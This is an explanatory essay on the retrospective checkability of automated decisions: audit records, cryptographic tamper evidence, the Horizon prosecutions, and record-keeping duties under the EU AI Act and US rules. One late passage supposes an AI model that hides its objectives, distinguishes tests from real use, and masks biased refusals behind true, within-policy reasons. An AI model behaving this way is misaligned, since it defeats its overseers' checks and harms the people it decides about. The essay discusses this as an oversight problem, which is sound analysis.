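# Retrospective checkability of automated decisions in regulated industries

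## What does it mean for an automated decision to be checkable after the fact?

An automated decision is retrospectively checkable if someone who was not present when the system made it can later verify the decision, and the constraints on it, from evidence. The person checking does not need to trust the organisation that ran the system. Checkability is needed wherever software makes or shapes decisions that people may later dispute, which in regulated industries now includes credit, finance, medicine and transport.

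Suppose a lender's AI system refuses a loan application in March, and the applicant disputes the refusal eighteen months later. By then the lender has replaced the model and rewritten its lending policy, and the employee who configured the old system has left. The lender could run her application through the current system, but that would only show what the system would decide today. What anyone can still find out about the March decision depends on what someone kept from that time.

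The lender here is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system and answers for its decisions. What it kept is, with luck, a *decision record*: the stored account of one decision. A *checker*, who may be a person, an official body or a program, would have to establish four things:

- what the system decided, and whether it refused the loan itself or passed the case to an employee who did;
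- which inputs it used, meaning the income, debts and credit history that reached the system, which may differ from what the applicant submitted;
- which *constraints were in force*: the policy, model version, settings, permissions and approvals that applied in March;
- whether anyone has altered the evidence since.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools, for example by sending messages or making payments. On this list, an auditor has to determine what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The loan list doesn't include responsibility, which matters much more when one firm supplies the model and another the credit data than when one lender does everything.

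A decision is checkable if the available records can establish whether it complied with the rules, even if they show that it did not. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) allows three verdicts on a claim about a system's conduct: supported, contradicted and undecidable. A claim is undecidable when a record needed to settle it is missing. For example, if the lender stored the applicant's figures and the refusal but not the policy version, nobody could say whether the refusal complied. Nian and colleagues prove that if a record format omits a field that a rule depends on, the rule is uncheckable however many events the log contains. The checker may not treat a missing record as proof of a violation. Zhao points out that a lost approval log is a failure of record-keeping, and the approval may still have happened.

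### Neighbouring terms

"Retrospective checkability" is not an established term of art. Several better-known words cover nearby ground, and writers do not use them consistently.

*Auditability* is the closest term to retrospective checkability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it to mean that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an AI agent decided and did. This meaning is close to retrospective checkability, but it also covers checks while the agent is still running. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) uses the word more broadly, for the capacity of a whole AI system, including its development, testing and maintenance, to be independently evaluated against set standards. Retrospective checkability is narrower because it concerns a particular decision that has already been made.

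*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes an international software standard that defines *traceability* as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between entities such as requirements and system elements. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) would have traceability cover more, including how a system came to be built and for what purpose. A lender could trace the refusal to a model version, and that version to a written requirement, without establishing whether the refusal met the requirement.

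*Reviewability* divides automated decision-making into stages, from commissioning the system to investigating complaints, and identifies the records to keep at each stage. Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that it does not specify the format of those records. Retrospective checkability tests whether the records kept are enough for an outsider to reach a verdict on a particular decision, such as a lender's refusal of a loan.

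*Explainability* concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions. Neither explainability nor checkability requires the other. A lender can give an applicant a clear explanation that nobody can verify. A checker can also confirm that a certain model, under a certain policy, refused her on certain figures, even if no one can explain the model's inner workings. In Verma and colleagues' account, auditability likewise does not depend on the system being inherently explainable.

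### Five properties that are easy to confuse

People who call a record "reliable" or "verified" may mean that it has any of several properties. Five are worth distinguishing, and a record can lack any one of them while having others.

| Property | It holds when | How it could fail in the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | nobody has changed the stored entries since the system wrote them | after the complaint arrives, an employee lowers the recorded income from $3,000 to $2,400 a month |
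| Completeness | the log contains every event that it should contain | the system scored the application twice and approved it the first time, but logged only the second run |
| Fidelity | the statements in the record are true | the record names an underwriter as having reviewed the file, and she never opened it |
| Conformity to the rules | the decision obeyed the constraints in force | the policy capped debt repayments at 40% of income; hers came to 35%, and the system refused her for exceeding the cap |
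| Rightness | the decision was a good one | the policy treated parental leave as unemployment, and the applicant had a secure job to return to |

Integrity, completeness and fidelity belong to the record, while conformity and rightness belong to the decision.

The most common confusion is between integrity and completeness, because a log that passes a cryptographic check seems to have passed every check. Zhao constructs a case in which an AI agent's log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments sent outside the firm, but the firm's mail gateway, which keeps its own log, recorded four. Nobody tampered with the three entries, and nothing in them indicates that there was a fourth email. Financial auditors have long tested separately whether recorded events occurred and whether every event was recorded, and they use sources outside the books for the second test. To learn of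 the missing approval, the loan checker would likewise need a *second writer*, a party beyond the lender's control that keeps its own record of the same events.

Fidelity is harder still to check. Brandes wrote a synthetic record of a labelling decision on which three annotators had split two to one. A falsified version changed the split to unanimous agreement and deleted the note of remaining doubt. It differed from the true record in 15 values but passed all four automated checks that Brandes had designed. Two hand-made records are a small sample, but the argument does not depend on sample size, because any procedure that reads only the record must give the same answer for a true record and a false one of the same form. Making a field compulsory does not help much either. In one of 25 real statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content, the field for the facts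 relied on contained the French word for "empty".

To test conformity, the checker needs the rules as they stood in March, stated precisely enough to apply. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) proposes a dispute procedure based on this requirement. Every system that people can challenge should come with a formal specification of its constraints, and the procedure treats a challenge as a request to verify that the system followed the specification in that case. The applicant whose repayments came to 35% of her income would win quickly under this procedure, provided that the record contained the true figure and the cap.

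Brandes gives a second synthetic record of the same kind. The rule was to flag any change to a clinical trial's registered outcomes made after enrolment began, but the system flagged a change made before the study had started. The record was truthful and complete, and it too passed every automated check. A reader could still find the error by applying the stated rule to the listed dates, because the record gave both accurately.

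Brandes groups conformity and rightness together as "merits". Separating them is helpful for regulated decisions, because a checker can often use a record and a rulebook to determine whether a decision conformed to the rules, but must judge the rulebook itself to determine whether the decision was right.

A decision can have all four of the other properties and still be wrong. An unaltered record may preserve a refusal based on a stranger's credit file. A complete log may show every step of a careless process, and a true one may show that the system ignored the cap. The refusal of the applicant on parental leave may have followed the policy exactly, and its record may be unaltered, complete and true, but it is still a bad decision. The check narrows her argument with the lender, which can no longer dispute what happened and has to defend the policy.

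The reverse also occurs. A lender may decide quite correctly and keep a record so thin that it cannot prove it.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Most technical proposals for protecting records rest on three tools.

A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. One definition in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *Cryptographic hash function* likens the hash to a fingerprint of the file. The hash is useful because it is infeasible to find a file that produces a given hash, or to find two different files with the same hash. NIST notes elsewhere that changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different digest.

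In the loan case, the lender would compute the hash of the decision record in March and give it to an outsider. Eighteen months later, the checker computes the hash of whatever record the lender produces and compares the two. If the hashes match, the record is the same to the last character; otherwise it has changed, though the checker cannot tell from the hashes what changed. An outsider needs to hold the March hash because a lender with the only copy could edit the record and replace the hash with a new one that matches. For large logs, operators link the hashes into chains or trees so that one hash covers many records.

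A *digital signature* ties a file to a key. The signer creates the signature with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to verify it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, this gives evidence of where the data came from and that nobody has altered it since, and makes it hard for the signer to disown it later. A signature does not keep the contents secret or guarantee that they are true, since a lender can sign a false income figure. The lender can also sign an edited version next year with the same key, so a signature protects the applicant much less against the lender than against outsiders who tamper with the record.

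A *timestamp* may be nothing more than a date field in the record, in which case, as Brandes remarks, it is a statement like any other. A stronger kind comes from a third party. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify how it works:

1. The lender sends the hash of its record to a time-stamping authority.
2. The authority attaches the time from a trustworthy clock and signs the result with a key reserved for that purpose.
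3. The lender stores the signed token beside the record.

The authority sees only the hash, so the applicant's finances stay private. The token is evidence that the record existed before the stated time. If the token is from March, the lender cannot have written the record in response to the complaint. If the lender later has to revoke its signing key, for example after a theft, the token can also show that the record was signed before the revocation.

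A time-stamp does not rule out that the lender stamped two versions in March and kept the more convenient one. The time-stamping protocol also allows an organisation to run a time-stamping authority for internal use, so the lender could control the recorded time itself.

Records may have to remain checkable for longer than the cryptography that protects them stays secure. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A lender that signs records today for use in disputes years from now has good reason to use the newer methods.

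### Protecting the record, testing it, and knowing against whom

These tools provide *tamper evidence*, which lets others detect a change to a record but does not prevent it. Someone has to compare the hashes, and if the lender's own compliance team does so, the applicant still has to take the lender's word for the result. The comparison therefore calls for a *disinterested checker*, who gains nothing from the result and whom the lender does not choose, pay or control.

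The checker's finding also needs a *threat model*, a statement of who might falsify the evidence, what they could do, whom the checker trusts and which dangers the test doesn't cover. Suppose the lender deposits a hash of each day's log with an outside body, and an independent examiner later finds that the log for the day of the refusal matches its hash. The match is strong evidence that a loan officer didn't edit the income figure after the complaint came in, but it can't show whether the lender's system recorded a false figure in March, because that figure would already have been in the log when the lender computed the hash.

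## Why should a decision have to be checkable later?

Keeping records that an outsider can test costs money and means storing personal data for longer than the business needs it, so a lender that expects few disputes could reasonably ask why it should keep them. The usual arguments concern accountability, the way courts treat official reasons, the applicant's chance of contesting a refusal, and deterrence. They rest on different premises, and some are better supported than others.

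### Accountability needs evidence

The political scientist Mark Bovens, quoted by Brandes, defines accountability as a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) applies the same model to automated decisions. The forum can be a parliament, a court, a regulator or auditor, a professional body or the public. In the loan case, the lender is the actor, and the forum might be the court that hears the applicant's claim.

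Suppose a court asks why a lender's automated system refused an applicant a loan, and the lender answers that her debts were too high. If the court has no other evidence, the outcome depends on how convincing the lender's witness is. Anyone who thinks lenders should answer for their refusals therefore has a reason to want evidence that doesn't rest on the lender's word.

A reviewer can sometimes judge a system from its overall results, without a record of each decision. For example, regulators investigated Apple Card after complaints that its algorithm gave men higher credit limits than women, a pattern that would show up in overall results. But an applicant who says that the lender refused her because of a wrong income figure needs the record of her own case, because overall results can't show which figure the lender used.

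Evidence is also useful only if somebody with the power to act reads and understands it. A lender could satisfy a demand for records by giving the regulator too many logs to review. Cobbe and colleagues call this strategic opacity when the lender does it on purpose, and inadvertent opacity when the lender didn't think about the reader. They also describe unwitting opacity, where staff never record something because they don't realise it will matter. Policy versions are probably most often lost this way.

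### Reasons given at the time

Courts that review government decisions care a great deal about when a reason was given. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's order on the grounds the agency acted on, as shown in the record. The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had decided to end a programme that gave protection from deportation to people who came to the country as children. After a lower court found the explanation inadequate, a new secretary offered further reasons in 2018, but the Supreme Court refused to consider them. According to Brandes, the judgment allows an agency to elaborate later on its original reasons but not to add new ones.

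The Court said that the rule makes agencies more accountable and spares litigants from chasing a moving target. A reason written after a dispute has begun is also weaker evidence, because the decision-maker by then knows which reason would win. It may be true, but Brandes points out that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation. After hearing from the applicant's lawyer, the lender could search her file for anything that would justify a refusal, and might find a late phone bill that the system never considered.

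The European Union goes further and requires its institutions to state reasons for their decisions. Its Court of Justice treats a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a defect even if the decision was lawful in substance. Cobbe and colleagues note that English law imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons, although failing to give them for a serious decision can sometimes be unlawful.

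Only part of this applies to private lenders. Public bodies may use their powers only for purposes the law allows, so their actual reason for a decision matters. A private firm can generally refuse a customer for any reason the law does not forbid, and Cobbe and colleagues explicitly do not propose holding private firms to public-sector standards. The point about evidence still applies, because a reason first given after a complaint is suspect whether it comes from a public body or a private firm.

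Legislatures also require private firms to give reasons for some decisions. US credit law requires lenders to tell people the specific reasons for a refusal. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, said this duty applies equally to lenders who use black-box algorithms. The bureau later withdrew this guidance, but the duty comes from the law itself. The duty would mean very little if a lender could choose the specific reason afterwards, so there is a good case for applying the timing rule to credit in practice, even though no court of administrative law will enforce it.

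### Contesting a decision, and deterring a bad one

A person cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded. Suppose a loan applicant suspects that the system misread her income. She can prove what she earned with her payslips, but if the lender recorded only the refusal, she cannot show that the system used a different figure.

A record of a decision doesn't give the person affected a right to challenge it, as Brandes acknowledges, and that person may not be allowed to see the record. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian case in which an applicant asked how an automated system calculated rental subsidies. The applicant got no answer, because the system belonged to a third party and its workings were protected intellectual property.

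The law could protect her even without a record, by making the lender lose whenever it cannot produce one. That would give lenders a strong reason to keep records. But it would punish an honest lender that lost a file as much as a dishonest one that deleted it, and nobody would learn what had happened. The law still needs a rule for who loses when evidence is missing, and the Post Office cases below show how much the choice of rule matters.

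The deterrence argument is that people behave better if they expect someone to check. Here, those people are the lender's staff, who choose the model, set the cap and decide whether to look at a file. The argument works only if they think a check is likely, care about the result, and find it harder to falsify the record than to behave properly.

The last condition is the doubtful one. Brandes reports that Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 practitioners about how record-keeping for accountability changes organisations. Most of those who noticed a change called it positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, put events into flattering categories, or falsified entries. The survey collected impressions and did not measure misconduct, so it can't show whether the good effects outweigh the bad. It does suggest that staff who expect a check will sometimes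 make their records look better instead of improving their conduct. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason to keep records that only the lender controls, but a better reason to keep records that the lender can't alter unnoticed.

### What reviewability would record

Cobbe and colleagues address these concerns with a method called reviewability, which identifies the records to keep at each stage of a decision process. The method comes from English administrative law, where judges mostly review whether a decision was made by a proper process rather than its merits. The table applies their four stages to the loan case.

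| Stage | What to record | What it could settle in the loan dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | the system's purpose and scope, impact assessments, contracts with suppliers and any right to audit them | whether the lender bought the model to advise its underwriters or to refuse people outright |
| Model building | where the data came from, how developers cleaned and labelled it, the factors they chose, training settings, test results | whether the developers considered applicants returning from parental leave |
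| Decision-making | inputs and outputs, versions and times, what staff saw and did, how the lender acted on the result | which income figure reached the model, and whether an underwriter looked at it |
| Investigation | audits, their findings and any repairs, who opened the records, what the lender disclosed and to whom | whether an earlier audit had already found the fault |

The fault may well lie in the first two rows, which are easy to overlook because nothing in them concerns this applicant. If the developers chose a factor that stands in for something irrelevant or unlawful, the record of her case will show the model working as designed.

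Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens at the decision stage. A manual that tells underwriters to review every refusal is poor evidence that anyone reviewed a particular one, since daily practice tends to diverge from written procedures over time.

Cobbe and colleagues recommend that the lender keep records that are relevant to the likely forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible. They don't recommend recording everything, because that would take vast storage, expose people's private data and leave reviewers with too much to sift. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because the lender has to guess in March what a court will want eighteen months later. Cobbe and colleagues offer a way to think about that guess but don't test it in a working organisation, so how well lenders would guess is unknown.

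### The Horizon prosecutions

The British Post Office prosecutions show what can happen when a court relies on computer records that the accused cannot check. Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system run by the technology company Fujitsu. It recorded counter transactions and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office expected the *subpostmaster*, the self-employed person who ran the branch, to explain the difference or pay it.

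More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the Horizon accounting system, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). In the previous 11 years there had been 90 convictions, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. That increase alone was a good reason to investigate whether subpostmasters had suddenly become far more dishonest or something was wrong with the accounts.

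In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could make a branch's accounts show shortfalls that did not exist, and that Fujitsu's staff could remotely insert or change transactions in those accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. A record could therefore be wrong from the start or become wrong later, and the accused had no way to discover either.

The law made this worse in 2000, when section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 ceased to apply. Until then, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. This summary of the test comes from Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, speaking in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

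The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office had wanted the change. The concern was that prosecutions might fail merely because evidence did not meet the technical requirements. After the repeal, courts presumed that a computer was working correctly unless evidence showed otherwise. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show it is not.

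The evidence a subpostmaster needed to rebut the presumption was inside Horizon, which the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. A rebuttable presumption is fair only if the accused can obtain the evidence needed to rebut it.

It is less clear that section 69 would have saved her. A prosecutor who trusted Horizon could have found a witness to say it was working, and the court would still have needed someone able to test that claim. Disclosure mattered at least as much. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021, it found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk by statute in May 2024 because reviewing so many cases individually would have taken years.

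Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised it, and that campaigners had to piece together the details themselves. According to Parallel Parliament, he described the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal, which the Post Office was opposing. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was still waiting.

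Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, and in March she proposed a milder clause that would have let a court admit challenged computer evidence only if reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both, and the bill became law in May as the Victims and Courts Act 2026. Parallel Parliament records that Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer, met the minister and got the impression that she meant to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

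The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee had not updated those rules on computer evidence by the end of June 2026, so the presumption was still in place. Its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, go from Part 18, on help for witnesses, to Part 24, on trials in magistrates' courts, without changing the parts on expert and hearsay evidence. The minutes of the committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* contain no item on computer evidence either.

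Other countries manage without it. Lord Arbuthnot read out a letter in which the minister said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany expects systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He observed that criminal courts in those countries continue to function. The United States is considering a federal rule on machine-generated evidence. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) states that the committee reviewed the proposal in May 2026.

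The loan applicant's dispute would be a civil case, and Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the civil rules would change too. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked the question closest to the applicant's position, which was how someone harmed by a glitch can make her case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. Abolishing the presumption would require the lender to prove more, but the applicant would still need a record and someone able to test it.

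### Does checking come too late?

An audit cannot undo permanent harm, such as a subpostmaster's years in prison or a patient's death from a fatal dose, even if the record of the decision is perfect. When a decision could cause such harm, mistakes should be caught before anyone acts on it.

This is true but incomplete. A record cannot replace approval in advance for such decisions, but automated systems repeat their errors, so a later check can still protect other people. A proper examination of the first Horizon prosecution would have come too late for that defendant but in time for the hundreds who followed. Similarly, checking a lender's system that misreads part-time income protects the next thousand applicants, even if the first loses the house she wanted.

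Checking everything beforehand is also expensive. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) ran six document tasks typical of financial firms through four families of AI models to find how much of the output a person must review to keep the remaining errors to 1%. With a plain tool that gave no indication of its confidence, a person had to review all of it. With tools that cited their sources and stated a confidence, the share fell to 49%, though 3 of the 20 configurations then exceeded the error limit. The documents were mostly synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the share in practice is probably higher. A hospital may decide that reviewing half its cases in advance is worth the money, but a lender with a million applications a year probably won't, and will have to rely on later checks for most of them.

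The objection is stronger where nobody looks at the records until a victim complains, because records don't protect people if nobody examines them. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. Only 62 had documents containing a forward-looking study of how the device performed once on the market.

### An unjust rule, faithfully applied

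The applicant whom the lender refused under its parental-leave policy may be worse off after a check, because the checker will confirm that the system followed the policy and the lender can cite that finding against her.

The danger is real and has long existed in administrative law, where review mostly leaves aside the merits of a decision. But the record can reveal the rule behind the decision. An applicant who doesn't know the rule exists will argue about her income, even if her income was never the problem.

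Cobbe and colleagues argue that developers should record which definition of fairness they chose, so that other people can dispute the choice. Their example is software that American courts used to score how likely defendants were to reoffend. Critics found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more than twice as likely as white ones to receive a medium or high score. The developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Both claims were true, but when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can meet both definitions of fairness, so somebody has to choose between them.

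They don't claim that this is enough. Good records will not show why the lender's business depends on refusing certain people, and a forum that finds a rule unjust still needs the power to change it.

### Should people understand the model first?

Modern AI models are hard to interpret, even for the people who build them. Some critics conclude that records of inputs and outcomes are a distraction and that nobody should rely on these models until researchers can explain what happens inside them.

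Konrad and colleagues accept that evidence about a model's internal workings is useful, but they object to making it the test of whether anyone may use the model, which they call the open-box fallacy. Their main comparison is with surgeons. Hospitals require surgeons to have training and pass examinations, monitor their results, and can take away their right to operate, but don't ask for a theory of how their brains reach a judgement. Konrad and colleagues propose that AI systems similarly need permission for a particular use, which outsiders can check and authorities can withdraw.

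They also argue that understanding a model doesn't mean being able to control it. A clinical study by Basu and colleagues found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and the model's output, which often failed to reflect that information. This is good evidence against treating inspection of a model's internals as a guarantee of safe behaviour. It can also be read as support for inspection, since only inspection revealed that the model had the information.

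The comparison with surgeons has limits too. A surgeon makes mistakes in one operating theatre, while a faulty model can make the same mistake at every branch of a bank at once. That is a reason to monitor models more closely than surgeons, but not obviously a reason to require an explanation of their inner workings before they are used.

*The Open-Box Fallacy* is a position paper about whether to allow a system into use. The case for later checking is easier to make, because a checker does not need to understand the model to find out whether the lender broke its own 40% cap. Cobbe and colleagues similarly argue that a reviewer can use the factors, the data and the outputs that staff relied on to test compliance with the legal duty to consider relevant facts and ignore irrelevant ones. Cryptographic methods, such as those in the 2017 paper *Accountable Algorithms*, can help confirm that a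 fixed rule produced a result without disclosing the rule.

Konrad and colleagues concede that inspecting a model's internals is plausibly the most direct way to find out whether it has acquired objectives that it conceals. Tests are unreliable here because models can often tell a test from real use. Records of real decisions avoid that difficulty, but they may not reveal the objective either. A model that favoured one group of borrowers could give each refused applicant a reason that was true and within policy, and a checker who reviewed the files one by one would find nothing wrong.

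## What do the rules of regulated industries already require?

Lawmakers wrote most record-keeping rules for regulated firms before those firms used AI. Nearly all the rules require some kind of record. The rules for US securities firms and drug makers also require that later changes to the record be visible. European data protection law gives people an independent body to complain to. None of the main rules on credit, securities, medicines, automated driving, data protection or AI requires a full decision record, tamper evidence and a disinterested checker for the same decision.

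### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law written specifically for AI. Its record-keeping duties apply to two groups of *high-risk* systems. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include judging people's creditworthiness. The second is AI that serves as a safety component in products that fall under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that need outside assessment. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. A lender that uses a credit model is a deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the model itself.

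The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because, according to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were running late. It did not change the wording of the articles on logs, documents and explanations.

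Article 12 requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The relevant events are those that help to identify new risks or substantial modifications, or that support the provider's monitoring after sale or the deployer's monitoring in use. These purposes all concern the system as a whole. A log could serve them well by showing that the lender's refusal rate was drifting upwards, without showing which income figure the system used for one applicant.

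The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit systems. Zhao observes that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. The article also doesn't mention detecting alterations.

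The designer of the log therefore has a lot of freedom. Article 12 doesn't expressly say whether a lender's log must cover every request or only one in a hundred, store the input or only its hash, or name the model version. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a trade publication's tutorial on AI evidence, points out that each of these choices can be sensible engineering and still make it impossible to answer a question that comes up later.

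Articles 19 and 26(6) cover how long providers and deployers must keep the logs. According to activemind.legal's *Article 19*, a legal reference page, providers must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires, so a bank has to check that law for its retention period.

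For other deployers, six months could be far too short. An employer that used AI to reject a job applicant in March could delete the log in September. If the applicant disputed the decision eighteen months after the rejection, the log would have been gone for a year. The applicant could argue that a suitable period for a hiring system lasts as long as people can bring claims about hiring. That reading is reasonable, but employers won't know whether courts accept it until the duty applies and somebody litigates.

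Both duties also cover only logs under the firm's own control. If a lender rents a model that runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may hold part of the evidence, even though it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the lending system. The 2026 amendments help somewhat. A provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and authorities can fine them if they don't. The duty doesn't cover free open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models.

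Article 18 requires providers to keep a different set of documents available to national authorities for much longer, until ten years after the system goes on the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, lists the technical documentation, the quality-management documents, the EU declaration of conformity and any approvals from outside assessors. A checker in 2036 might therefore be able to read how a provider designed its model in 2028, long after the log of any particular refusal had been deleted.

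According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a deployer that bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system must, if the affected person asks, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The article sets no time limit for asking and does not give the person access to the log. A deployer could therefore owe an explanation after lawfully deleting the records needed to check it.

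It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 today. ComplexDiscovery reports that it has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments postponed only parts of the Act's Chapter III. But the right covers high-risk systems, and the amendments did postpone Article 6, which classifies the Annex III uses as high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to Annex III directly, and that legislators could easily have postponed it too. The applicant's reading seems better, since the lender's would leave the article with no effect for sixteen months, but the amending regulation does not settle this.

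Some systems may be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, those duties apply to a system that was on the market or in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one lawfully sold unit exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a lender could start using a scoring model in November 2027, keep the design unchanged, and refuse applicants for years without any logging duty under the Act. Lenders regularly retrain credit models, and it isn't clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. In practice, a lender would need dated records of every version to prove that the design had stayed the same.

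The Act requires providers to give national authorities access to logs on a reasoned request, and deployers to cooperate with those authorities. Under the amended Article 77, a public body that enforces equality law can obtain documents the Act requires through the national market surveillance authority, which must ask the lender for them if necessary. Such a body may be more useful than Article 86 to an applicant who suspects discrimination, because the body could compare her file with other people's.

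The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over a smaller group of systems, mainly those whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. The European Union regulation lets the office enter premises, copy records, order a firm to retain data and appoint independent outside auditors. The office has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, but many deployers may delete their logs after six months, and an order to retain data cannot recover logs already deleted.

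### Six rules compared

All the rules in the table bind the firms they cover, but the AI Act's logging duties do not apply until the dates above.

| Rule | What the firm must record | Must alteration be detectable? | Who may inspect | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | events relevant to risk and to monitoring the system | no express duty | national authorities; the AI Office for some systems | at least six months, unless other law differs |
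| SEC Rule 17a-4 (US broker-dealers) | orders, trades, communications and other business records | yes, with an audit trail; the alternative is storage that nobody can rewrite | the SEC, self-regulatory bodies and state regulators | three or six years for most records |
| Regulation B (US credit) | the application, the information used to assess it, the notice and the reasons | no | federal agencies that supervise or enforce credit law | 25 months after the notice; usually less for business credit |
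| 21 CFR Part 11 (US medicines) | the date and time of every entry, change and deletion in an electronic record | yes | the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | as long as the underlying record |
| UN Regulation 157 (automated lane keeping) | activations, overrides, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, collisions | no express duty, but the store must resist manipulation | whoever national or regional law allows | no fixed period; the oldest entries go first when the store is full |
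| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) (EU data protection) | no set record; the firm must explain the logic of an automated decision | no | the person affected receives the explanation; data protection authorities and courts can see more | no fixed period |

### Where changes must show

US securities law has one of the most explicit rules. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) governs how broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, keep their records. For 25 years it required them to keep electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow ordinary storage if the firm keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, including the name of any person responsible, and can re-create the original record. If an employee changes the time on an order ticket from 10:31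 to 10:29, an examiner should be able to find both times, the employee's name and when the change was made.

The firm runs this audit trail itself and doesn't have to deposit hashes with an outsider, so the examiner relies on the firm's system to have logged the change. A broker-dealer with electronic records also used to need a third party who could give them to regulators if the firm did not. Since the 2022 amendments, it may appoint one of its own executives instead. Rule 17a-4 requires a record and tamper evidence and gives regulators the right to inspect, but it does not require anyone disinterested to check a particular trade.

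The rules are weaker on what a record must contain. A companion rule, 17a-3, requires an order ticket to show details including the terms, the account, the times, the price and the people responsible, but it does not require the version of any model that proposed the trade. An examiner could confirm that a ticket was genuine and unaltered and still not know which constraints the AI system was working under.

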